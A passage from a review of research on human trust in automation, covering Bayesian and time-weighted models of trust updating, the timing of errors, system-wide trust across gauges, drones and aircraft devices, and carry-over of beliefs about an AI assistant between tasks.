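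People seem to discount old evidence. Researchers had 240 people estimate an aid's reliability after every decision, then fitted several models of learning to those estimates. In most conditions the reliability shifted during the task. Among people whose estimates clearly favoured one model, the Bayesian model, which assumes a fixed reliability, fitted best for no more than 9% in any condition. The most successful model overall combined a slow-moving estimate with a fast-moving one, and switched to the fast one when the two were far apart.

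### One rating or forty

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment shows why the timing of a rating matters. Participants ran a simulated plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. The pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. A single rating at the end would have come 20 trials after the last fault.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the trial-by-trial equation that Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings:

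T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

Here T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F is the occurrence of a fault and a is random noise. The φs determine how much the previous trial matters, and the As are the weights of performance and faults. These coefficients are the same on every trial, so a fault has the same immediate effect on trial 40 as on trial 26, whereas in the Beta-Binomial model the effect shrinks as the record grows. To distinguish the two models, researchers need trust ratings from just before and after faults at different points in a session.

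Yang and colleagues had enough ratings to measure each adjustment. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. This difference might suggest that people give errors too much weight. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) allows for the difference by giving successes and failures separate weights in a Beta model.

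However, when trust is above one half, an error changes it more than a success does, even if both are weighted equally, because the error is further from what the user expected. If trust is m, the loss from an error is m/(1 − m) times the gain from a success, so at 0.75 the ratio is three to one. Trust at the end of the memory experiment averaged about 71 out of 100, which implies a ratio of about 2.4. The observed ratio was about 2.7, so ordinary updating could account for most of the imbalance.

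The aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of these adjustments, but a less reliable aid produced more downward ones, so trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the 70%, 80% and 90% groups. A final rating reflects the sum of all the adjustments, so it can't show whether trust reached 74 by rising steadily or by collapsing and recovering.

Repeated ratings are also more precise. Final trust in the 90% group had a standard deviation of 15 points. With one rating each from two groups of 25 people, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 8.5 points, roughly twice the cost of an error. People's average adjustments after errors had a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points, so rating the same 25 people before and after errors gives a margin of about 2. (The margin would be wider for a single error, because these adjustments are averages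 over several.)

People's trust can change in different ways, so an average curve may not resemble any one person's trust. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a driving study in which participants rated their trust at each intersection. Initial trust varied widely. It typically fell sharply once participants noticed that the automation was imperfect, then recovered during a later run of reliable performance. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted a separate Beta model to each participant and found three distinct types of trajectory.

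### Early errors and late errors

In the Beta-Binomial model, the order of successes and errors does not affect a user's final estimate. Nine successes followed by an error produce the same estimate as an error followed by nine successes. Experiments that vary only the timing of errors therefore test whether people weigh all their experience equally.

Sanchez had 120 people, half aged 18 to 24 and half 65 to 75, operate a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They kept a square centred on the screen by hand while an automated system watched for deer. The system made 11 errors in 240 fifteen-second events, so it was 95.4% reliable. Ten of the errors were false alarms for half the participants and misses for the other half, and the eleventh was of the opposite type. The errors occurred throughout the hour for one group, in the first half for another, and in the second half for a third.

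Participants rated their trust only at the end. Those who met all the errors in the second half gave lower ratings than either of the other groups. Sanchez attributes this to how recent the errors were, but also suggests that half an hour of perfect performance may have raised people's expectations. A single recent error can't fully explain the difference, because the group with errors throughout the hour also met its last error two minutes before the end. The late group had seen more errors in the last half hour, and may have judged the system mainly by that period.

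Older participants trusted the system more than younger ones when errors came early or throughout, but not when they came late. A researcher who tested only one timing could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about age.

The experiment also shows how long reliance can take to change. Participants could check for deer by pressing the space bar. Among younger adults whose system erred throughout the hour, the group that experienced misses and the group that experienced false alarms checked the alarms about equally often for the first 30 minutes. In the last 30 minutes, the misses group checked much less, apparently because they had learned that their system's alarms were trustworthy. A half-hour experiment would have found no effect of error type on reliance during alarms.

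Even among younger adults who encountered all the errors in the first half, the same difference appeared only after the system had stopped making mistakes. Each group had only ten people, so the timing is approximate, but it suggests that the response to an error can develop long after the error.

Freel and colleagues studied the timing of errors in a much shorter task. Their 364 participants imagined working with an image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. The classifier either made no errors or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or somewhere in between. The error was severe for some participants and minor for others. Everyone rated their trust on a five-point scale after the last image.

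Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity mattered more when the error came late, with trust averaging 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a minor one. All the significant comparisons were in the military setting. When the researchers excluded participants who saw no error, the effects of timing and severity remained barely significant, but the evidence for an interaction between them weakened (p = .08).

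People who saw the error first went on to see 13 correct classifications. One recalled, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." People who saw it last had no chance to regain trust before the rating. The experiment therefore can't show whether a late error reduces trust more or only leaves less time for it to recover. Asking for a rating after each image would distinguish these two explanations.

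Other research has found that early errors do more harm. Freel and colleagues cite a study by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe mistakes lowered trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end. Hoff and Bashir also thought early errors were more damaging. The disagreement may partly be due to looking at different outcomes. A late error strongly affects a rating given immediately afterward, while an early one can make people stop using a system and so miss its later successes.

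### Constant and changing reliability

Most experiments keep a system's reliability constant, which makes groups easier to compare but can affect how people behave. In the 1993 companion to Singh's flight simulation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitored the automation worse when its reliability stayed at either of two constant rates than when it alternated between them. An experimenter who had tested only the constant rates would have found poor monitoring at both and might have concluded that reliability hardly matters.

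Participants' lapses took about 20 minutes to appear, so a ten-minute test could have missed them. The experiment measured how well participants detected failures, so it is evidence about reliance and doesn't show whether trust changed in the same way.

Even if reliability changes, users may take a long time to notice. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. In training, they learned how the aid performed when it was 75% or 90% reliable. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or, without warning, was 5 or 10 points lower. Participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined.

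After 20 trials, the aid's reliability would have had to fall by about 18 points from 75%, or 16 points from 90%, for half the participants to report a decline. After 100 trials, drops of 2.5 and 4.6 points would have been enough. The 20-trial figures are extrapolations, since the largest actual drop was 10 points. A drop from 90% to 85% is hard to notice in 20 trials because it adds only one expected error, from two to three, which could easily be bad luck. In 100 trials, it adds five.

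Longer observation also gives people more time to report a decline that has not happened. The model's coefficients imply that, by trial 100, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of falsely reporting a decline in the 75% reliable aid and about a 9% chance for the 90% reliable aid. Some of the apparent improvement in detection therefore comes from false reports.

In a 2024 experiment at Dalhousie University, reliability changed much more. Ninety-eight people judged whether briefly displayed images contained more blue or more orange squares, with recommendations from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45, in steps of ten percentage points. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

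Both versions of the aid were right 225 times in 300. Under the Beta-Binomial model, a user whose estimate started at 0.8 with a prior weight of 10 would end at 0.75 with either version. Her estimate of the improving aid would drop to 0.55 after the first 50 trials and then climb, while her estimate of the deteriorating aid would rise to 0.97 after the same number of trials and then decline. A user who gave more weight to recent trials would end with much higher trust in the improving aid than in the deteriorating one.

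In the experiment, trust in the deteriorating aid fell after a delay, roughly as expected. But trust in the improving aid also fell, and kept falling even when the aid was perfect. Dalhousie's account suggests that people had learned early that the advice was worthless and stopped checking it. They also received no feedback on their answers, so they could easily have missed the improvement. Neither simple updating nor a preference for recent evidence would raise trust if users didn't see the successes.

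The researchers then tested 49 more people with an aid that was right 70% of the time at first and became perfect by the fourth block of 50 trials. Trust in this aid rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. But during the first block, people trusted it less than the earlier participants had trusted the aid that was right half the time. A 50-trial study would have ranked the two aids in the wrong order. The researchers recruited the second sample later, so differences between the two groups of people may explain some of the initial difference in trust.

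### Errors that cost the user nothing

If users can check every recommendation without effort, they don't need to trust the system, and a wrong recommendation does them little harm. This may be why participants in Li and colleagues' study, who could see the road for themselves, gave even the least reliable pedestrian warning a middling trust score.

In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, changes in trust depended on the consequences of a recommendation as well as its accuracy. When participants had first chosen correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if it corrected a mistake and by 1.2 if they had already been right. Being able to check seems to reduce both the gain from a success and the loss from an error. These two effects could keep trust ratings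 fairly flat, but flat ratings would not show that users would be equally calm if they had to depend on the aid.

If users have no way to check the system, they may never discover its errors, as the experiment at Dalhousie University shows. A better design lets them check, but only by giving something up. In the farm simulation, looking outside took less than a second on average, but participants could not steer the square while they looked, so the number of looks was a meaningful measure of how much they relied on the automation. Alternatively, users can commit to an answer before learning whether the system was right.

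### When a flat score shows robust trust

Researchers have a reasonable case for taking a flat trust score at face value. After 81 successes in 90 trials, one more error should lower a Bayesian user's trust by less than a point, so someone who barely reacts may have judged the system well. A researcher who expects every error to damage trust will mistake good calibration for indifference. Trust may also survive a serious failure. Freel and colleagues cite work by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people continued to rely on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

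But continued reliance can be a habit. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on repeated use of AI, distinguishes inertia from learning and notes that researchers don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. In the study of 240 people's reliability estimates, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47% of the people with clear results, depending on the condition. This was especially common when the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for a while and then returned to 90%. Those people's estimates stayed flat despite the drop.

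Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. Among the Dalhousie participants with the improving aid, trust fell while their accuracy rose with the aid's reliability. They probably took more of its good advice than their trust ratings suggested, although the experiment did not measure reliance directly. People's behavior could likewise change while their trust ratings stay flat.

Several kinds of data would help to distinguish robust trust from the alternatives.

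| Possible reason for a flat score | What further data would show |
|---|---|
| Trust is robust | People notice an isolated error and their next rating hardly changes, but trust falls when errors become frequent |
| Few people saw an error | Trust falls among those who noticed one and stays the same among the rest |
| Trust had already recovered | A rating immediately after the error is lower than the ratings before and later |
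| People are not updating | Ratings and checking stay the same even after a large, lasting fall in reliability |
| Nothing depends on trust | A difference appears when checking costs time or money |
| The questions measure general trust | People give similar scores to a reliable and an unreliable system |

The most informative addition to these tests would be a real decline in reliability after the isolated error. Trust ratings would stay flat after one error whether trust is robust or the user fails to update it, but they should fall after repeated failures only if trust is robust. Researchers would need to record which errors each person noticed, since a user who overlooked the decline would also give flat ratings.

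They would also need to decide in advance how small a change counts as no change, because a non-significant result from a small sample is compatible with a large fall in trust. Anthis and colleagues set such a margin before collecting their data, though for a different question. They treated a 5-cent difference in bids as meaningful when comparing the effect of easy errors with that of two additional errors. A trust score would count as flat only if the whole confidence interval for the change lay within the chosen margin.

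The margin would have to be much smaller for general trust. Suppose a person's general trust in automation is 0.9 and has the weight of 1,000 past trials. If she counts one error by a new system as one more trial, her general trust should fall by less than a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, which is too little for any questionnaire to detect. So if her score stays flat after a single fault, the fault may have had no effect on her general trust, or she may have updated normally from a long history.

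## Several aids in one system: whether one fault lowers trust in all

A fault in one aid may change someone's trust in the other aids in the same system, even if the fault is too small to change her trust in automation as a whole. Suppose a car has adaptive cruise control, a lane-keeping camera and a collision warning, and the cruise control brakes hard on an empty road. If the driver still bases her trust in the other two aids on their own records, she has component-specific trust, which Lee and See would call high functional specificity. If she treats the three aids as one unit and the fault lowers her trust in all of them, she has system-wide trust.

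### Two gauges below a flight display

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice tested whether people trust several aids as one system or trust each aid separately. Rice, Winter and colleagues describe the task in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while watching two gauges for system errors. Each gauge had an automated aid, whose advice participants could follow or ignore. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition.

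Keller and Rice found that people used the perfect aid less when the other aid was unreliable than when both were perfect. The perfect aid's advice was equally good in both cases, so people with component-specific trust should have used it equally. The drop is what we would expect if people had system-wide trust. Rice and colleagues note that the original evidence was behavioural, so it directly shows a loss of reliance and only indirectly a loss of trust.

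Trust can also be partly system-wide. Suppose a person's trust in an aid is a weighted average of that aid's own reliability r and the average reliability R of all the aids:

trust = (1 − w)r + wR

In this model, a person's trust in an aid is a weighted average of that aid's own reliability and R, the mean reliability of all the aids, where w is the weight on R. If w is 0, her trust is purely component-specific, and if w is 1, she trusts every aid equally. With one aid at 100% and another at 75%, R is 87.5%. A person with a w of 0.4 would trust the good aid at 95 and the bad one at 80, so the bad aid lowers her trust in the good one by 5 points. Researchers call this a "pull-down" effect and usually count any amount of it as system-wide trust, so the term "system-wide trust" covers people who barely distinguish between aids as well as people who do so quite well.

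The experiment had several weaknesses. It had few participants, all from one university. There were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half the system. Participants were also flying an aircraft, which may have left them too busy to track each gauge's reliability separately.

### Four gauges and no aircraft to fly

Rice and Geels tried to answer these objections in a 2010 study, which Winter, Rice and Reid (2014) describe in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. Rice and Geels dropped the flying task and used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. The unreliable aid missed real problems, whereas in the earlier study it had raised false alarms. They also varied how much participants knew about the aids and whether participants received feedback.

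Participants still relied less on the perfect aids, even when they had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. The information and feedback did improve their overall performance. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, reported similar results with four gauges and aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Performance improved, but how often people agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

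Therefore, neither a heavy workload nor ignorance of which aid was faulty can be the whole explanation. Participants may have doubted the figures they read, or been affected more by errors they saw than by a percentage on a screen.

The effect persisted with more gauges, but the experiments can't show whether people average the aids' records or judge a system by its worst part, because the tasks and types of error changed along with the number of gauges. If people average the records, each extra good aid should reduce the loss of trust. With one aid at 70% and the rest perfect, R is 85% for two aids, 92.5% for four and 96.25% for eight, so the most trust a good aid could lose falls from 15 points to less than 4. If people judge a system by its worst part, adding good aids should make no difference.

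### False alarms spread further than misses

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark raised the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), and compared false alarms with misses. Research on warning systems divides people's responses in two. Compliance means acting when an aid signals a problem, and reliance means holding back when the aid is silent. A nurse who hurries to a bed when the monitor sounds is complying with it, and one who stays at her desk while it is quiet is relying on it. (This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than the usual one, which covers both.)

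With a single aid, false alarms and misses seem to have the separate effects that Hoff and Bashir describe. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 people performed a flight task with a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. False alarms affected only their compliance, and misses affected only their reliance.

The pattern was different with eight aids. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, describe a version in which the first aid was 70% reliable and made either only false alarms or only misses, while the other seven were perfect. Both types of error damaged people's use of the perfect aids, but false alarms did more damage than misses to both compliance and reliance.

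False alarms may lower trust in the other aids more than misses do, because people notice false alarms more. Someone who responds to an alarm and finds a normal reading on the gauge knows at once that the aid was wrong, but she discovers a miss only if she checks a gauge when its aid is silent.

### Four drones, one of them inaccurate

Gauges are simple and look alike, so Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) used a more realistic task in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. Shaw (2022) gives details of what appears to be the same experiment in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*. 161 students supervised four simulated drones, whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. Students could accept a label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of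 the time and the other three were always right. Some students knew each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response, while others had neither.

When one drone was inaccurate, students without this information trusted all four about equally and checked them about equally often. This is weak evidence for system-wide trust, because a student who senses that some labels are wrong but can't tell which drone is responsible has good reason to lower her trust in all four.

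The informed students provide a better test of whether one fault lowers trust in all the aids. They trusted the inaccurate drone less than the other drones, so the information made their trust more specific. But Walliser and colleagues found that these students still rated the accurate drones as less trustworthy, and checked labels more often, than when all four drones were accurate. The more specific trust ratings also did not lead to better performance.

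Making the drones look different doesn't seem to stop distrust from spreading between them. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave half their participants four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and distrust spread across these drones just as it did across identical ones. In the most recent test, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two drones while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone again made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

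When one fault makes operators distrust every drone, they waste time checking drones that work perfectly. Designers of AI teams face a similar problem. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), some AI models responded to one teammate's failure by re-checking others that had never failed, although the samples were small.

### Oxygen masks that drop by mistake

Passengers know much less than operators about the machines they rely on. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight on which an alarm sounds and the oxygen masks fall. The pilot announces that the automation controlling the masks has failed and that there is no emergency. A control group imagined the same flight without the incident. Everyone rated their trust in the masks' automation, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seats' video screens, from −3 (extremely distrust) to +3 (extremely trust).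 Participants who imagined the failure gave lower ratings than the control group, and in most cases they trusted the other devices nearly as little as the masks.

Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans. They then asked another 120 about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. Overall trust was much lower after each failure, but their main test averaged trust in all five devices, including the failed one, so part of the drop was distrust of the masks or the fuel light.

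Mehta and Rice (2016), in *System Wide Trust*, avoided this problem by also analysing the results without the masks. They surveyed 392 people, half in the United States and half in India, and added five ratings of people: the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the head of maintenance and the airline's chief executive. Trust fell in both the other four devices and the people. Among Americans, the failure accounted for about 27% of the variance in trust in the other devices and 19% of the variance in trust in the people. Among Indians, the figures were about 12% and 10%.

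The failure also made participants feel worse, by about 2.5 points on average among Americans and 1.5 among Indians. Statistically, these feelings accounted for much of the link between the failure and lower trust. Mehta and Rice conclude that people based their trust on emotion. But participants reported feelings and trust in the same survey, so lower trust may instead have caused the worse feelings, since someone who decides that an aircraft is unsafe will also feel worse about being on it.

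The surveys by Rice and colleagues offer some support for the role of emotion. People who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail also lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the aircraft scenario and 18% in the car scenario. Age, gender and income did not predict the loss, but only about 50 people in the first survey and 60 in the second read about a failure, too few to rule out modest effects of a dozen personal characteristics.

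A hypothetical flight has other limits as evidence. Nobody was in danger or had to decide whether to rely on anything, and some participants may never have flown. Rating ten things in a row on the same scale may also encourage similar answers. A more serious problem is that nothing went wrong on the control group's flight. The other group imagined an alarm and a possible emergency as well as an automation failure, and any fright might lower trust in everything on board. A third group, in which a crew member released the masks by pressing the wrong button, would show how much of the drop was due to the automation.

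### One voice or four

If people trust or distrust aids as a group because the aids seem like one thing, designers might prevent this by giving each aid its own character. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested this idea with 82 students and a simulated smart home. Students set the lights in four rooms to given levels, either with a slider or by asking a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice.

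All the lights worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room lights worked correctly only 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and how often students used the automation.

| | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
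| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust with one voice and component-specific trust with four, because only students with one voice changed their trust in the rooms that still worked. But that trust rose, and distrust of the living room did not spread in either group, so the study can't show that separate voices prevent distrust from spreading. The students with one voice seem to have judged the working rooms by contrast with the living room. Their trust also ended up better calibrated, since 65 is closer than 42 to the level of trust warranted by a perfect system.

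The effect on behaviour is also uncertain. Use of the good rooms rose only in the one-voice group, but the researchers found no significant effect of the number of voices on how use changed from room to room. Every assistant had a humanlike voice, so the experiment compared one character with four. Four silent assistants with different names might have had the same effect.

Distrust spread between gauges and between drones but not between rooms. Lopez and colleagues suggest that it spreads when people are under pressure and have little choice about how to use the automation, whereas their students had no time limit and could easily set the lights themselves. Workload can't explain everything, because distrust still spread when Rice and Geels removed the flying task. But people have little reason to become suspicious when the task is easy and errors are harmless.

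Experience may matter as well. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, operators' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others, and Muir and Moray found that distrust did not spread between independent components. Lopez and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray's studies were among the few to last several days, whereas most experiments with multiple aids take about an hour. People may trust a system as a whole partly because they have not yet learned which of its parts fail together. The plant's components also did visibly different jobs, while eight gauges or four drones look like copies of one product.

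### When one fault is evidence about the rest

Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to distrust landing gear because of a fault in the oxygen masks. Whether it is depends on what the two have in common. Suppose each of two aids has a 4% chance of a fault of its own, and there is a 2% chance that something they share is defective and makes both faulty. The chance that a given aid is faulty is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98, or 5.9%. The chance that both are faulty is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04², or 2.16%. If one proves faulty, the chance that the other is faulty too becomes

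0.0216 / 0.0592 = 0.36.

The user should therefore be about six times as suspicious of the second aid as before. If the aids shared nothing, the chance would stay at 5.9% whatever happened to the first.

A fault in one aid can be a reason to doubt another if the two share software, maintenance or a maker. If a hospital's infusion pump confuses milligrams with micrograms, and the hospital's dose calculator uses the same code to convert units, a nurse should stop trusting the calculator until someone has checked it. An airline that let a mechanic skip the inspection of the oxygen masks may also have let him skip the inspection of the landing gear. A company that invented the test results for its smoke alarms has given its customers a reason to doubt its carbon monoxide alarms, even if the two products have no parts in common.

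Suppose a rental car's low-fuel light comes on because a float in the tank stuck that morning. The antilock brakes use other sensors, so the driver has no reason to trust them less. But if the light has been faulty for months and the rental company ignored it, she may reasonably wonder what else the company has ignored. The car's parts are the same in both cases, so the difference in her trust comes from the explanation for the fault.

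Passengers in the oxygen-mask surveys did not know what had caused the failure or how reliable the other devices had been. They could therefore defensibly lose some trust in the landing gear, and in the head of maintenance and the chief executive, who are responsible for the aircraft's condition. A loss of trust in the video screens is harder to defend, since they matter little to safety, though they too need maintenance.

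Participants in the gauge experiments had better information. Suppose a faulty aid errs 30% of the time and a sound one never does. If the second aid's first ten answers are all correct, the 36% chance that it is faulty should fall to about 2%, and after twenty correct answers it should be less than a tenth of a percent. An aid's own record soon outweighs any suspicion caused by another aid's errors, provided the user can see whether its answers are right. People who kept doubting a perfect aid despite accurate information and feedback were making a mistake.

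This mistake is understandable, however. Outside a laboratory, four identical drones would probably run the same recognition software, so an error by one would be a good reason to check the others. Shaw similarly argues that component-specific trust may be more accurate only if the parts differ in function. Robot swarms are harder to judge because each robot coordinates its movements with its neighbours. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its robots degraded, even after accounting for how well the swarm found its targets. People may have been too cautious, or they may have reasonably expected the damage to affect the swarm later. Letting a fault in one system lower trust in an unrelated one is harder to justify, though *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task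 Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that people do this.

Sometimes a person should stop using aids that work properly, even if she still trusts them. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all its independent subsystems work. If one fails, the operator should shut down the others too, although she has no reason to trust them less.

Rice and colleagues recommend training operators to know which systems depend on one another, and designing displays that make independent systems look independent. Passengers can't take a training course, but a pilot could tell them the cause of a fault. In the surveys, the pilot said only that the automation had failed. If he had added that the fault was in a cabin ceiling sensor that the flight controls don't use, passengers would have had a reason to keep trusting the autopilot. Comparing the two announcements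 would test whether distrust spreads because people don't know what the systems share, or spreads even when they know the systems share nothing.

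## One AI assistant on three tasks: how beliefs carry over

The gauges and drones were separate aids that people tended to treat as one system. A general-purpose AI assistant is one system, but it does many jobs and may do some much better than others. Someone who has seen it misread a bus timetable has to decide whether to let it check her grammar. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested how experience with such an assistant on one task affects what people expect of it on the next.

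### Ten questions on each task

The 240 participants, all American adults, used a simulated assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatically correct, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures. Each of the three tasks had ten questions, making 7,200 trials in total. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on three of the grammar questions, six of the travel questions and nine of the picture questions. The assistant did worse than chance at grammar, since each sentence was either correct or incorrect. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

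Before each task, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant would get the next question right. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one, and estimated again the chance that it would get the next question right. The estimates measure beliefs about the assistant's accuracy, and the choices measure reliance on it.

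To compare participants with an ideal Bayesian, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held her first estimate, so they asked what she would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. In the Beta-Binomial model, the gap between these two beliefs is 1/(n + 1), where n is the weight of her prior belief, measured in trials. Someone who starts at 70%, and would move to 73% after a right answer and 63% after a wrong one, has a gap of 0.10 and therefore a prior weight of 9. Many people's answers did not fit the model, for example because they said their belief would fall after a right answer. Under the strictest checks, the researchers could use only 3,430 of the updates.

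### How much carried over

In the main statistical model, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3.0 points higher on the next. In a simpler model, the predicted difference was 4.3 points. Starting estimates for the travel and picture tasks were within three points of those for the grammar task after adjusting for the previous belief, and neither difference was significant. People seem to have started each task with an opinion of the assistant in general rather than of its ability at that task.

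However, the correlation between tasks doesn't prove that experience on one task changed expectations of the next. A person who is always optimistic about AI will give high estimates at the end of one task and the start of the next, even if she ignores her experience on the first. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with herself, the carry-over fell from 3.0 points to 0.4 and was no longer significant.

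That comparison probably underestimates the carry-over, because with only two transitions per person, chance variation can hide it. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to end it high too, then return to her usual level at the start of the third. Her starting estimate falls after her ending estimate has risen, which looks like the opposite of carry-over.

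Varying the order of the tasks provides better evidence, because it made the assistant's accuracy on the previous task unrelated to how optimistic a person was. People who had just seen the assistant get 90% right started the next task about 5 points higher (with a margin of error of about 3 points) than people who had just seen it get 30% right, so some belief did carry over. If the two groups' beliefs differed by 15 points at the end of the previous task, about a third of that difference carried over. If they differed by 30 points, about a sixth did.

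Even this evidence has a weakness, because grammar was always the assistant's worst task and pictures always its best. People may have started low after the grammar task because of the assistant's errors or because of something about grammar questions. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by showing everyone all three levels of accuracy but varying which task had which level.

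### Slow learning or unchanged answers

Within each task, participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis by the same researchers, found that the updates were uneven rather than uniformly small. Estimates did not change at all after 67% of trials, but when they did change, they moved 95% as far as the rule required on average.

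The 95% figure is probably too high as a measure of learning, because selecting only estimates that changed favours large responses, which is why the paper presents it as a description of the data. But the 67% figure may understate how responsive people were. Suppose someone with a prior weight of 10 believes, after seven questions, that the assistant is right 70% of the time. Another right answer should raise her estimate by only 1.7 points, and if she thinks in round numbers she will leave it at 70%. A wrong answer should lower it by 3.9 points, a change she is more likely to report. Participants were indeed more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

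### Disposition on every new task

Participants who were generally more inclined to trust automation also gave higher starting estimates. Each additional point on a five-point trust scale went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher, or 7.3 after adjusting for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking. The analysis combined starting estimates from all three tasks, so two thirds of them came from people who had already used the assistant for a different task. Biswas and colleagues nevertheless describe the estimates as beliefs held before any feedback.

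In the luggage study, dispositional trust hardly predicted trust in the detector after 20 minutes of use. A new task may make disposition matter again because the user's earlier experience is less relevant, but the researchers in the three-task study did not report whether disposition had a smaller effect on the third task than on the first.

Among people who thought the assistant equally likely to be right, those with a higher propensity to trust still relied on it more. Each additional point on the propensity scale was associated with about 34% higher odds of letting the assistant answer, the same increase as believing it to be about 17 percentage points more accurate. People who felt able to answer a question themselves were less likely to hand it over.

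### Should people start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would fully reset their beliefs about the assistant between tasks, so they count any carry-over as a bias. This is correct only if an assistant's accuracy on one task is no evidence of its accuracy on another. But the same model may handle every task, and a weakness such as overlooking part of an instruction could cause errors in both a travel plan and an answer about a picture.

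A simple model shows how much carry-over would be rational. Suppose an assistant's accuracy on a task is

m + g + d,

where m is the average accuracy of such assistants, g is how much better or worse this assistant is in general, and d is how much better or worse it is at this task. If g and d vary independently, with variances V_g and V_d, the correlation between an assistant's accuracy on two tasks is

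ρ = V_g/(V_g + V_d).

If g and d are also normally distributed, a user who ends her first task with belief b should start the second with

m + ρ(b − m).

Each extra percentage point in a user's belief after the first task should therefore raise her starting belief on the second by ρ points. For example, a user who expects 65% accuracy from an average assistant, ends the grammar task at 45% and thinks ρ is 0.3 should start the travel task at 59%. She should return to 65% only if ρ is zero, which means that no assistant is better than another overall. A carry-over of 0.3 would be too high if assistants' abilities on different tasks are unrelated, and too low if they are closely related. The experiment doesn't show which is true of real assistants.

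Carry-over misled participants in the experiment. The assistant's accuracy averaged 60% across the three tasks, so participants who started with the 30% task saw it average 75% on the other two, and those who started with the 90% task saw it average 45%. Poor performance on the first task therefore predicted better performance later. Participants could not have known this, and outside the experiment poor early performance is rarely a reason to expect improvement.

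The short tasks and complete feedback also make it hard to know how much carry-over to expect elsewhere. After only ten trials, a person's first estimate still has a large influence. Someone who has used an assistant for a year has much more evidence about the tasks she does often, so carry-over should matter mainly when she tries something new.

The researchers showed participants the correct answer on every trial so that they could measure how participants updated their beliefs. They point out that people who use AI for programming often get quick feedback too. But a traveller may find out that one museum is closed and never learn that her assistant also missed a faster train. Where feedback is rare, a mistaken expectation from an earlier task could last much longer.

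### Trusting an agent with some jobs and not others

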